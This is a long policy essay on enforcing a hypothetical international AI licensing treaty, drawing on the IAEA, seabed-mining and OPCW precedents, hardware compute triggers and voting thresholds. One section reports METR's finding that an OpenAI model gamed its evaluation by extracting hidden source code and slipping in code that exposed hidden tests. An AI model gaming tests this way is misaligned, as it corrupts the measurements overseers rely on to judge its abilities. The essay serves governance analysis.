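The simplest remedy for bias on a board of states is to bar members from voting on their own cases. The IAEA's Statute has no such rule, so a state on the Board can vote on its own alleged noncompliance. Members lose their vote if they fall two years behind on their contributions, unless the General Conference excuses them, but an accusation of hiding a weapons programme does not by itself suspend their vote. The UN Charter has a partial rule, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement.

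The sponsoring state could reply that denying it a vote undermines the argument for a board. If those who must carry out a revocation should decide on it, the sponsoring state has the best claim to a vote, because its police would have to enter the data centre. But it also has the strongest reason to misuse that vote. The best answer is probably to give it a full hearing but no vote. It could then challenge the evidence, and the other members would learn what it might be willing to enforce.

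Where each state has one vote, excluding the sponsoring state makes little difference to the count. In the hypothetical case, a finding needs eight votes whether or not the sponsor can vote, because eight is a simple majority of both fifteen and fourteen members. The sponsor's three allies will vote against a finding, so the accusers need eight of the other eleven members under either rule. Even when some members abstain, the sponsor's vote changes the result only if the others favour a finding by a single vote.

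Excluding the sponsoring state's allies too would make more difference, but the treaty would have to define "ally". Military pacts are easy to identify, while dependence on the sponsoring state's chips, loans or AI services is much harder to measure, and most of the board's members might be dependent in this way. The sponsoring state could also have more influence before the vote than during it. Barring it from the members' private deliberations as well as the vote would at least make it harder to trade favours during those discussions.

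With weighted votes, excluding the accused licensee's sponsor can let a single state decide the case. If A is the sponsor and loses its vote, B holds 35 of the remaining 60 votes, enough to decide alone. A and B might be the United States and China, in either order. Excluding a sponsor that wants to acquit would then give the decision to a rival that may want to convict.

If the treaty excluded A but kept the original threshold of 51 votes, B, C and D would all have to agree, so A could block a finding by winning over just one of them. A threshold of 70% of the remaining votes, or 42, would work better in this example. B would need support from C or D to find A's developer in noncompliance, and neither C nor D could block that finding alone. B could still block it, but as A's rival it is unlikely to want to.

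Some licensees would have ties to more than one state. An American company might train its models in the Gulf with money from the host government, and both governments would have an interest in the case. Under the law on seabed mining, if a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor its application. An AI treaty could use the same test to decide which states lose their vote in a case.

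### Seabed contracts

The closest thing to an international licence is a contract to explore the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the ocean floor beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may look for minerals there. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). A company can hold one only if a member state sponsors it.

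Under the seabed regime, the sponsoring state must ensure, through its own legal system, that the company keeps to its contract. The state is not liable for damage from the company's failures if it has adopted laws and taken measures reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. The regime thus treats a company's breach separately from a failure by its government.

The Authority's Council, a board of 36 states, supervises the contracts. It seeks consensus first. If that fails, a 1994 agreement requires a two-thirds majority on substantive questions and lets groups of states, called chambers, block a decision. The major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the main exporters of the same minerals from land each have a four-member chamber. Developing countries among the other members form the last chamber. A measure fails if a majority in any chamber opposes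 it, so three of the four investor states could defeat a proposal that the other 33 members supported.

An AI treaty could create a similar chamber for the states that sponsor licensees. The chamber would make the treaty much more attractive to the United States and China, since no sponsor would have to fear the votes of countries without frontier developers. It would also let sponsors protect one another, because a government that expected its own developer to come under suspicion next year would have good reason to vote against a finding this year.

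Article 18 of the Convention's Annex III makes it hard to take a contract away. The Authority may suspend or terminate a contractor's rights only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the contract's fundamental terms and the mining rules, or has failed to obey a final, binding decision in a dispute. For other violations, or in place of suspension or termination, the Authority can impose a fine in proportion to the seriousness of the violation.

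The seabed test would be far too lenient for some breaches of an AI licence. A developer might finish a single secret training run before anyone noticed. The violation would be serious and wilful but hardly persistent, and nobody would have had a chance to issue a warning. An AI treaty could keep the seabed test for late reports and poor records, where a second chance does little harm, and allow revocation after a single violation when a developer conceals a large run.

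Article 18 also bars the Authority from carrying out a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court. The exception is an emergency order, which the Council can issue to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The IAEA's Statute has no comparable delay. States can take disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but Article XII.C does not require the Board to wait for the outcome.

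Courts can help with enforcement as well as delay it. A final decision on the rights and obligations of the Authority and a contractor is enforceable in every state that has joined the Convention. If an AI treaty copied that provision, a judge in the sponsoring state could order a data centre to close even if the government wanted it to stay open. This would work best in countries whose judges are willing to rule against the government.

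### The inquiry into two mining companies

The Authority is now trying to decide whether contractors have broken the terms of their contracts. In April 2025 Donald Trump told federal agencies to make deep-sea mining easier under American law, including in international waters. The United States is not a member of the Authority. The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, then sought American permits through its US subsidiary. Two other TMC subsidiaries already held contracts from the Authority, as Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* explains. They are Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), sponsored by Tonga. Each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor.

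The Council responded in 2025 by asking its Legal and Technical Commission, an expert body, to investigate possible noncompliance by contractors. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), the Council insisted on due process and an effective opportunity for both the contractors and their sponsoring states to respond. The Commission has to consider law as well as fact. Contractors must act in accordance with the Authority's legal framework, and according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), the inquiry concerns attempts to go around it. TMC announced its American plans publicly, so the hard part is deciding whether those plans put NORI and TOML in breach.

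The Council discussed the inquiry in March 2026. NORI and TOML then sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. NORI announced its case on 5 June, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, and its contract was due for renewal in July. The companies complained that the Commission had singled them out for "specific attention" without notice and that the Authority had never disclosed the basis for its decisions. NORI also alleged that the Authority had treated its extension application differently from other companies' applications.

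On 18 July the judges gave both companies part of what they wanted, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). They ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedures and questions well enough for the companies to give a meaningful reply, but they refused to suspend the inquiry. The Authority had argued that no binding action had yet taken place and that it had promised to treat the companies fairly. The judges thought its promises were too general and noted that it had left requests for clarification unanswered.

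The judges found only that these protections were plausible as legal rights, which was enough for an interim order, and they have yet to rule on whether the Authority violated them. Gerard Barron, who runs the company, overstated this finding when he said in a statement from TMC (2026) that the judges had confirmed the protections as legal rights.

An AI treaty could also adopt the limit the judges set on their own review. They said they would check whether the Authority had followed a lawful procedure in deciding if the companies had complied, but would not substitute their own view for its decision. This leaves the decision with the states that have to enforce it and lets the accused company take complaints about unfair treatment to an independent judge. It does little to protect a licensee if the board follows a fair procedure but has already made up its mind.

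Later in July the Authority extended NORI's contract, although the inquiry was still open. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported the decision after the Council's session of 13 to 24 July. Nauru's government welcomed it, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). On 1 August the environmental group WWF still described investigations of contractors as under way, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). No finding against either company seems to have followed by late November.

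Renewal dates could cause the same trouble for an AI board. If a licence expires during an investigation, refusing to renew it punishes the developer before anyone has established a breach, and renewing it for a full term weakens the investigation. A short extension with extra inspections would avoid both problems.

The Council could probably overrule Nauru or Tonga without much fear, because both are small countries. But the American government matters most to TMC, and the United States has not joined the Authority, so it has no vote there for the Council to take away. If the Authority terminates the contracts, TMC may still mine under American permits. A board of states can hold a great power to a decision only if that power has joined the regime, which is one reason the founders of an AI board might offer the United States and China generous terms.

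Even a board with every important state on it would have to meet before it could act. The IAEA's Board holds five regular meetings a year, and extraordinary ones when needed, so a run like the suspected one could start and finish between two regular meetings. The board could let the head of the secretariat suspend a run until the board could meet. Or the states could agree in advance that a specific event would suspend the run automatically.

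## The case for automatic technical triggers

A technical trigger takes effect without a meeting, and it is hard to stop by lobbying because states agree on the consequence in advance. A government that wants to protect its developer can offer a board member a loan or a trade deal, but it has nobody to bargain with if the suspension follows automatically from a meter reading. It could have lobbied while states were writing the rule, but it didn't yet know whether its own developer or a rival's would trip the trigger first.

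The strongest argument is probably deterrence. Suppose inspectors detect 90% of secret training runs, but a board revokes the licence in only a third of the cases they bring. A developer planning such a run then faces a 30% chance of losing its licence. Automatic revocation would raise that chance to 90% without any more inspectors.

Speed may also matter more as an agreement ages, because a procedure that was fast enough when the states signed could be too slow a few years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause frontier AI and watch each other for cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later takes less time to reach the frontier where they paused, and the other side has less time to respond.

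Some triggers are legal and others are built into hardware. A legal trigger attaches a fixed consequence to an event, such as a refused inspection, but people still have to establish that the event happened and carry out the consequence. A hardware trigger acts by itself, as when chips stop working because nobody has renewed their licence.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

The best-developed legal trigger comes from Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Goldschmidt (2018) wants the UN Security Council to adopt a generic resolution, one that names no country and applies to any state the IAEA finds in noncompliance. He has pressed the idea for years. On the day Iran announced that it would resume nuclear research, he called for a version with three automatic steps (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

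Goldschmidt's main evidence is the delay in acting on Iran and North Korea. In September 2003 the IAEA's Board called on Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but the Board's resolutions are not legally binding, and the Security Council did not make the demand binding until December 2006. Iran had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz in November 2003, and he argues that by early 2006 nobody could have compelled it to return to having none. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, but the Council took no binding action until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

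Under his resolution, a finding would set off the following sequence.

| Step | Who acts | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of noncompliance | IAEA Board | No |
| Wider access for inspectors and a halt to work on nuclear fuel | Security Council, at the IAEA's request | Yes |
| Report on whether the state has complied within 60 days | IAEA Director General | Fixed deadline |
| Meeting on sanctions, if it has not | Security Council | Yes |
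| Choice of sanctions | Security Council, subject to veto | No |

The state would also have to sign new safeguards agreements for each of its nuclear facilities, and these agreements would stay in force even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wider access and the halt would last until the IAEA could conclude that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

So the middle of the procedure is automatic, but the beginning and the end are not. The beginning is the more serious gap, because the sequence starts with a finding by the Board, and states have never agreed on what noncompliance means. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an earlier article by Goldschmidt, proposes a partial fix in which any special report by the staff on a single state would count as a report of noncompliance unless the staff expressly wrote that it was not. He recognised that the staff might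 respond by putting serious breaches in their annual report instead, but he thought the risk very low, since a breach they had played down might later turn out to be part of a secret programme. Under this default, the Board could still decline to make a finding.

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, proposed something much harsher. If a violator resisted correction, the Council would suspend all its international commerce in the third week, stop commercial flights in the fifth, impose a blockade in the seventh and take military action in the ninth. Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, discusses both plans and sympathises with their aim, but he doubts that the permanent members would agree to either. Normally the five of them must all consent before the Council acts. Under an automatic system they would, in effect, all have to consent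 before it stopped. Russia and China had used their vetoes, or the threat of them, to protect Iran and North Korea, and Ford could see no reason for them to give that up. (States later accepted something close to it for one country, in the "snapback" that could restore UN sanctions on Iran.)

He also objected that automatic sanctions would in effect leave the decision to the IAEA's Board. He had attended its meetings as an American official from 2003 and thought it had become badly politicised over Iran. If the Board could trigger sanctions, he argued, each vote would matter more and its members would come under greater pressure. He thought the idea had a chance only in a modest form, in which extra inspection powers would be automatic but the Council would still decide on punishment.

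An AI treaty could avoid some of this by choosing triggers that take little judgement to establish, such as a licensee turning inspectors away or failing to hand over logs. In the hypothetical case, the treaty could give the licensee ten days to account for its electricity use and suspend its large runs if it did not. The suspension would not require a vote by the board, where the sponsoring state has allies.

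The treaty would also have to specify what ends the suspension. Another of Ford's objections is that Iran tended to open a secret site to inspectors once somebody had found it and then kept the site, which he compares to letting a caught burglar buy the stolen goods. If an AI developer could end its suspension by declaring the run it had hidden, it would lose nothing by hiding the next one, because it would still have the model. An automatic suspension therefore needs a further penalty for concealment, and somebody will probably have to decide how large that should be.

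### From counting operations to stopping chips

A hardware trigger would not depend on a board's finding or on anyone's willingness to close a data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls meant to stop any training run above an agreed size.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed box with a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data transfers and counts its arithmetic operations. Training is spread over thousands of chips, which constantly pass partial results to one another. With each partial result, the second processor would send a receipt for the operations that went into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers training began with, would give the total for the finished model. If a run was about to exceed its authorised total, the hardware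 would halt it. A chip could also disable itself if somebody tampered with the box.

The receipts matter because a simple limit on each chip is easy to evade. A run of 10^26 operations needs 10^21 from each of 100,000 chips, but only 10^20 from each of a million. A developer could also split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

Another version, called offline licensing, limits how many operations each chip can perform under a licence. When a chip reaches the limit, it shuts down or slows severely until the operator enters a new licence. The licence can arrive on a physical device, so this works even in a data centre with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate later through firmware, the basic software built into a chip.

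Training continues while a board argues, so delay benefits the sponsoring state. Offline licensing removes that advantage. If chips need a new licence every week, training stops unless somebody renews it, and a seven-week run needs six renewals. The licence must, however, expire before a run can reach the compute limit. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month, so weekly licences could interrupt the larger run but not the smaller one.

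Somebody still has to issue the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect renewal to be automatic in normal conditions, but the issuing authority could refuse it, for instance if a chip had moved to a prohibited country. An official with that power could stop a developer without a hearing, and a government might reasonably fear that a foreign body could switch off computers its hospitals or army depended on. Requiring several parties to approve a refusal would reduce this danger but bring back some of the bargaining the trigger was supposed to remove.

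The hardware is not ready either. Al Ramiah and colleagues collect the following estimates, most of which date from 2024.

| Mechanism | Resistance to tampering | Research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed second processor that counts operations | High | Several years |
| Chip licences enforced by firmware | Low | Up to a year |
| Limits on connections between chips | Medium | Less than a year |
| Encryption that locks a model's weights | High, with secure hardware | One to five years |

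The mechanisms that could arrive soonest are easier to defeat. A well-funded developer might tamper with firmware or forge a licence. Limits on connections are losing their value because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth such training used to need. Experts also disagree about whether secure hardware could work between rival states. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

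### What inspectors can measure today

A trigger can be no better than the measurement behind it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks verifiers could check some things now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models. Verifiers cannot yet reliably check what is going on inside a model.

The total computation in a training run is fairly easy to define but hard to verify when someone is determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests treating verification as accounting. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check that the results matched. The data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden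 run. The reruns must take place on computers that both sides trust, which the report describes as very difficult to arrange between rival governments.

Telling training apart from other work is the central problem in the hypothetical case, since the licensee claims that it was serving customers. Electricity records may not settle the question. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to fool them. They are more hopeful about making the forbidden use impractical. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside, enough to send text to customers but not to exchange the much larger updates that training requires. A licensee that had wired the chips that serve its customers this way could quickly answer the accusation by showing inspectors the connections.

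Location is easier to check, at least for declared chips. Inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras immediately. Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its responses, which show roughly how far away it is. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

Undeclared chips are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's public-source catalogue of large data centres covers facilities holding only 15% of the chips. Satellites can help because big data centres need unusual cooling equipment. One classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

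Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, which at the speed assumed above would complete a run of 10^25 operations in a month. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility ten times that size. A hardware trigger would fire at such a site only if the device was in the chips before they disappeared. Triggers are therefore best suited to licensees' declared data centres.

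Tests of a model's abilities are the least reliable basis for a trigger. Secure features on recent chips could let an inspector run an agreed test without seeing the developer's model, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these features may not withstand attacks by a state. They add that the science of testing is still at an early stage, so even an authentic result may be weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

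For now, people have to do what the technology cannot. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concludes that verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off until remote methods mature. Inspectors who are always on site could at least respond to an alarm without having to travel.

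### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose the regime tests each of its ten licensees every week, or 520 times a year in total. If the test wrongly signals a breach 0.5% of the time, it produces 2.6 false alarms a year. If one licensee commits a breach every five years and the test catches it 90% of the time, there are only 0.18 true alarms a year, so about 6% of all alarms are real. Suspending a licensee at every alarm would therefore punish an innocent developer roughly every 20 weeks.

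With n tests a year, a false-alarm rate of f, b breaches a year and a detection rate of d, the share of alarms that are real is bd/(bd + nf). Because n is large and multiplies only f, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it gives a false alarm 2% of the time and detects 90% of real breaches, and the trigger fires only when both tests indicate a breach.

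| Rule for suspending a licensee | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 2.6 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Both tests, fully independent | 0.05 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Both tests, but the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 1.3 | 0.16 | 11% |

If the tests are independent, the regime would wrongly suspend a licensee about once in 19 years, but it would catch 81% of breaches instead of 90%. The first test alone would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to make wrongful suspensions that rare.

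Independence between tests is difficult to achieve, as the last row suggests. If both tests use the same electricity records, a faulty meter will make both wrong. A count of operations from the chips and a visit by inspectors would be a better pair, because they are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. An alarm from the chip count could trigger the inspection, and the licence would be suspended only if the inspectors confirmed the alarm.

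A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is also optimistic for any licensee that works close to the limit. About two in three of the electricity estimates described earlier fall within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. At that accuracy, a developer would have to keep its runs below about 35% of the limit to keep false alarms that rare. If two in three estimates fell within a factor of 1.2, its runs could reach about 63% of the limit. Developers would in effect face a lower limit than the one in the treaty, and how much lower would depend on how accurate the instruments were.

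Deterring breaches raises the share of alarms that are false. If the trigger reduced breaches to one every twenty years, fewer than 2% of the first test's alarms would be real, and even with two independent tests the share of real alarms would fall to about 44%. States would see mostly false alarms and might conclude that they no longer needed the trigger.

A secretariat or a board would receive the same doubtful alarms, but it could ask questions before acting. The case for acting automatically is therefore strongest where a false alarm does little harm. Pausing a training run for two days while inspectors check the logs might be tolerable two or three times a year, but revoking a licence that often would destroy the regime.

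### Three scores for one model

Someone has to decide in advance what an automatic trigger measures and how to score it, and those choices can determine whether a licensee is found in noncompliance. The trigger still looks objective because nobody decides anything when it fires.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on others it slipped code into its submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

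| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

If a licence had automatically suspended any developer whose model had a time horizon above 24 hours, OpenAI could have continued under the standard rule but would have had to stop under the other two. An automatic trigger would have had to use one of the three figures, and METR considered none of them robust. METR instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

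States could fix the scoring rule in advance, as METR did, so that officials couldn't choose it after seeing whose model had failed. This would not remove the uncertainty, since the interval under METR's standard rule runs from well below 24 hours to well above it. Somebody would also have to decide which attempts were cheating. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the treaty would have to fix the wording too.

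A scoring rule that works for research can also create bad incentives in a licence. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a developer close to the limit would benefit from leaving the cheating uncorrected. Counting cheating as success would remove that incentive, but it would give a model that found the answers the same credit as one that solved the tasks.

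Who runs the test also matters. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information. METR says the lawyers did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the trigger on computation, partly because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Counting operations leaves less room for argument than testing does, but it still leaves some. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One proposal has a separate limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, while another would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. A treaty would also need a rule on whether failed runs count.

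### Who changes the threshold

Any fixed limit on computation that states choose will gradually stop covering the models it was meant for, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. The limit therefore cannot be in the main text of a treaty if amendments take as long as they do at the IAEA.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the limit, which it could lower when a model matched earlier performance with less computation. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without full approval by Parliament. A panel could act quickly, but its members would face the same pressures as a secretariat's staff, and the stakes would be higher because one change would affect every licensee.

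Setting a general rule fairly is still easier than judging a single developer fairly, because a government that argues for a high limit must accept that its rivals will benefit too. This protection is weaker when there are only ten licensees, because everyone will know whose next run a lower limit would stop. Giving notice of a change would be fairer to that developer, but it would encourage all ten to start their largest runs before the change took effect. States could instead write a yearly reduction into the rules, so that the limit fell on a known schedule unless the panel changed it.

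A falling limit eventually becomes too low to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10^23 within five years. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could complete such a run in nine days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, which makes it hard to spot from above. The panel would then have to choose between a limit too high to cover dangerous models and one too low for inspectors to check.

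Somebody must also be able to lift a suspension after a false alarm. If one official can do it, the sponsoring state knows whom to lobby. If the board has to do it, the treaty must specify how many votes are needed, and whether the suspension continues or lapses when the members cannot agree.

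## The case for supermajorities and reversed votes

On a fifteen-state board that decides by simple majority, eight governments can find a licensee in noncompliance. If a rival of the sponsoring state has three reliable allies on the board, it starts with four votes and needs only four more, which it might win with a loan or a threat. If a finding needed twelve votes, the rival would have to persuade eight other governments, most of which would gain little from ruining the licensee. A supermajority rule therefore protects a compliant licensee from a hostile bloc. The United States and China would probably want at least this much protection before they joined, much as the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto in the 1946 talks on controlling atomic energy.

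Supporters of a high bar also argue that it makes findings easier to enforce. A finding passed with eight votes can leave seven governments that opposed it or did not vote, and the licensee could rent data centres or sell its services in any of those countries. If twelve votes are required, at most three such governments remain. Supporters add that if the accusers cannot find twelve governments to vote for a revocation, they probably could not find twelve to carry it out, and it is better to learn this before the regime issues an order that would be ignored.

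That argument works only if the twelve include governments that can enforce a finding. A dozen states that neither make chips nor host data centres can pass a finding but can't do much about it. Weighted votes could give more say to the states with more power to enforce, but they would have the same drawbacks as on any board.

A high bar may also lead governments to present better evidence. A government that can win with eight safe votes doesn't need to persuade anyone, but one that also needs two or three undecided states has to show them its case and perhaps settle for a milder remedy.

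### Who can block a finding

If a board has n members and a finding needs q votes, the blocking minority is n − q + 1. This formula counts all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the hypothetical case, the sponsoring state and its allies have four votes, so they can block a finding that needs twelve votes but not one that needs eight or ten.

To see how each threshold affects the two errors, suppose that every state judges the case honestly, is right 80% of the time, and errs independently of the others. The chance that the board finds a guilty licensee in breach is the sum of C(15, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(15−k) over every k from the threshold q to 15, where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from 15. For an innocent licensee, the chance of a breach finding is the same sum with 0.8 and 0.2 swapped.

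| Votes needed | Blocking minority | Guilty licensee found in breach | Innocent licensee found in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 6 | 93.9% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 4 | 64.8% | 0.0001% |
| 15 (consensus) | 1 | 3.5% | Practically zero |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten seems reasonable if false findings are very harmful, because it makes them about 37 times rarer and still catches 94% of breaches. Raising it from ten to twelve prevents very few additional false findings, since they are already very rare, and lets a third of guilty licensees escape. Requiring consensus would clear almost every guilty licensee, even with an entirely honest board.

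Some members will not be honest, and the table changes a good deal when they vote in blocs.

| Votes needed | Guilty licensee found in breach, if its sponsor and three allies always vote no | Innocent licensee found in breach, if four hostile states always vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 0% | Practically zero |

As its supporters claim, a two-thirds rule protects an innocent licensee with powerful enemies, cutting its risk of a noncompliance finding from 16% to about 1%. But it helps a guilty licensee with powerful friends even more. In a dispute between two great powers, the board might contain both blocs, and the other seven members would decide. A simple majority would then convict a guilty licensee 97% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires ten votes, those figures would fall to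 58% and 0.04%. If twelve votes were required, no finding could pass, because only eleven members would be open to voting for one.

Governments will prefer different rules depending on which bloc they worry about. States that sponsor licensees will tend to fear the hostile bloc and ask for a threshold of ten or twelve votes, while states without developers have more to fear from an unpunished breach.

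The assumption of independent mistakes makes high thresholds look safer than they are. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, used it to show that a large group of fairly reliable judges is very reliable. But the states on a licensing board would mostly read the same report from the same inspectors. Suppose that one report in ten is misleading, and that each state judges correctly 85% of the time when the report is sound but only 35% of the time when it is misleading. Each state is still right 80% of the time on average, yet the chance of a false finding under the two-thirds rule rises from about one in 9,000 to one in 18. A simple majority would do only slightly worse, at one in 11. Requiring more votes does much less to guard against a mistake in shared evidence than against mistakes that states make separately. A second team of inspectors with its own instruments would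 probably protect an innocent licensee better than requiring two more votes.

The treaty also has to say whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all members or only to votes cast. If a finding needed two thirds of the votes cast, rather than ten votes out of fifteen, the accused licensee's sponsor would find it harder to block. If three members abstained while the sponsor and its allies voted no, eight votes would be enough, because eight is two thirds of twelve. A government afraid to vote against a great power could then help the accusers by abstaining.

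### Syria loses its vote

Abstentions mattered when states punished Syria for using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them. All 193 members meet in its Conference. Between those meetings, a 41-member Executive Council makes the major decisions, according to FDD (2021).

In March 2017 aircraft attacked the Syrian town of Ltamenah three times in a week, twice with sarin, a nerve agent, and once with chlorine, which they dropped on a hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people. The OPCW's fact-finders could establish that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name culprits, but its mandate ended that November. So in June 2018 the members created a new team to identify those responsible. The British-led proposal easily won a two-thirds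 majority, according to The Moscow Times (2018). The accusers needed that supermajority before the new team could investigate who was to blame.

The team reported on 8 April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out all three attacks. The Council then adopted a decision by vote rather than by consensus, as HSToday reported. The Convention required the support of two thirds of all Council members, or 28 of the 41, so abstentions did not lower the threshold. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference adopted the decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2021), which suspended Syria's right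 to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office.

France led the proposal with the support of 46 member states, and the OPCW suspended a member's rights for the first time since its creation in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*), and the result depended on how the OPCW counts votes.

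| Basis for the count | Share in favour | Two thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| States that voted yes or no (102) | 85% | Yes |
| All states taking part (136) | 64% | No |
| All members (193) | 45% | No |

The Conference uses the first of these, since it counts only members "present and voting", according to The Trench, a website on disarmament. Had it counted as the Council does, the motion would have fallen 42 votes short. Even under the rule it used, 44 votes against would have defeated the motion, so Syria's supporters needed to persuade 29 of the 34 abstainers to vote no. They fell far short, but Syria was poor and isolated. A state that sold AI services to half the world would have a much better chance of winning 29 more votes.

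Syria's allies objected to the procedure as well as the result. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting, a speaker, apparently Russia's representative, complained that Western states had violated the Convention's norms and its longstanding practice of consensus. Under the Convention, members should seek consensus on matters of substance, but they can decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach it.

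The case gives only weak support to the claim that a finding with many backers is easier to enforce. Governments did not have to enforce the suspension, since the OPCW simply stopped counting Syria's vote. The organisation cannot expel a member, as Syria Direct points out, though it can recommend collective measures and take grave cases to the UN. The Conference did not agree on collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria until November 2023, when it cited the country's continued possession and use of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2023). The Syrian government still did not disclose the truth about its chemical weapons. Real cooperation began after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, which was not the result of any OPCW vote.

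Syria's rights were then hard to restore. Under the 2021 decision, the suspension would end once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed everything the Council had asked of it. The new government let inspectors into sites, handed over documents and amended the old declaration, but 19 of the 26 issues the staff had raised were still open on 29 June 2026 (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The Conference had already bypassed its own condition in November 2025 by authorising the Council to decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made", though it added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)).

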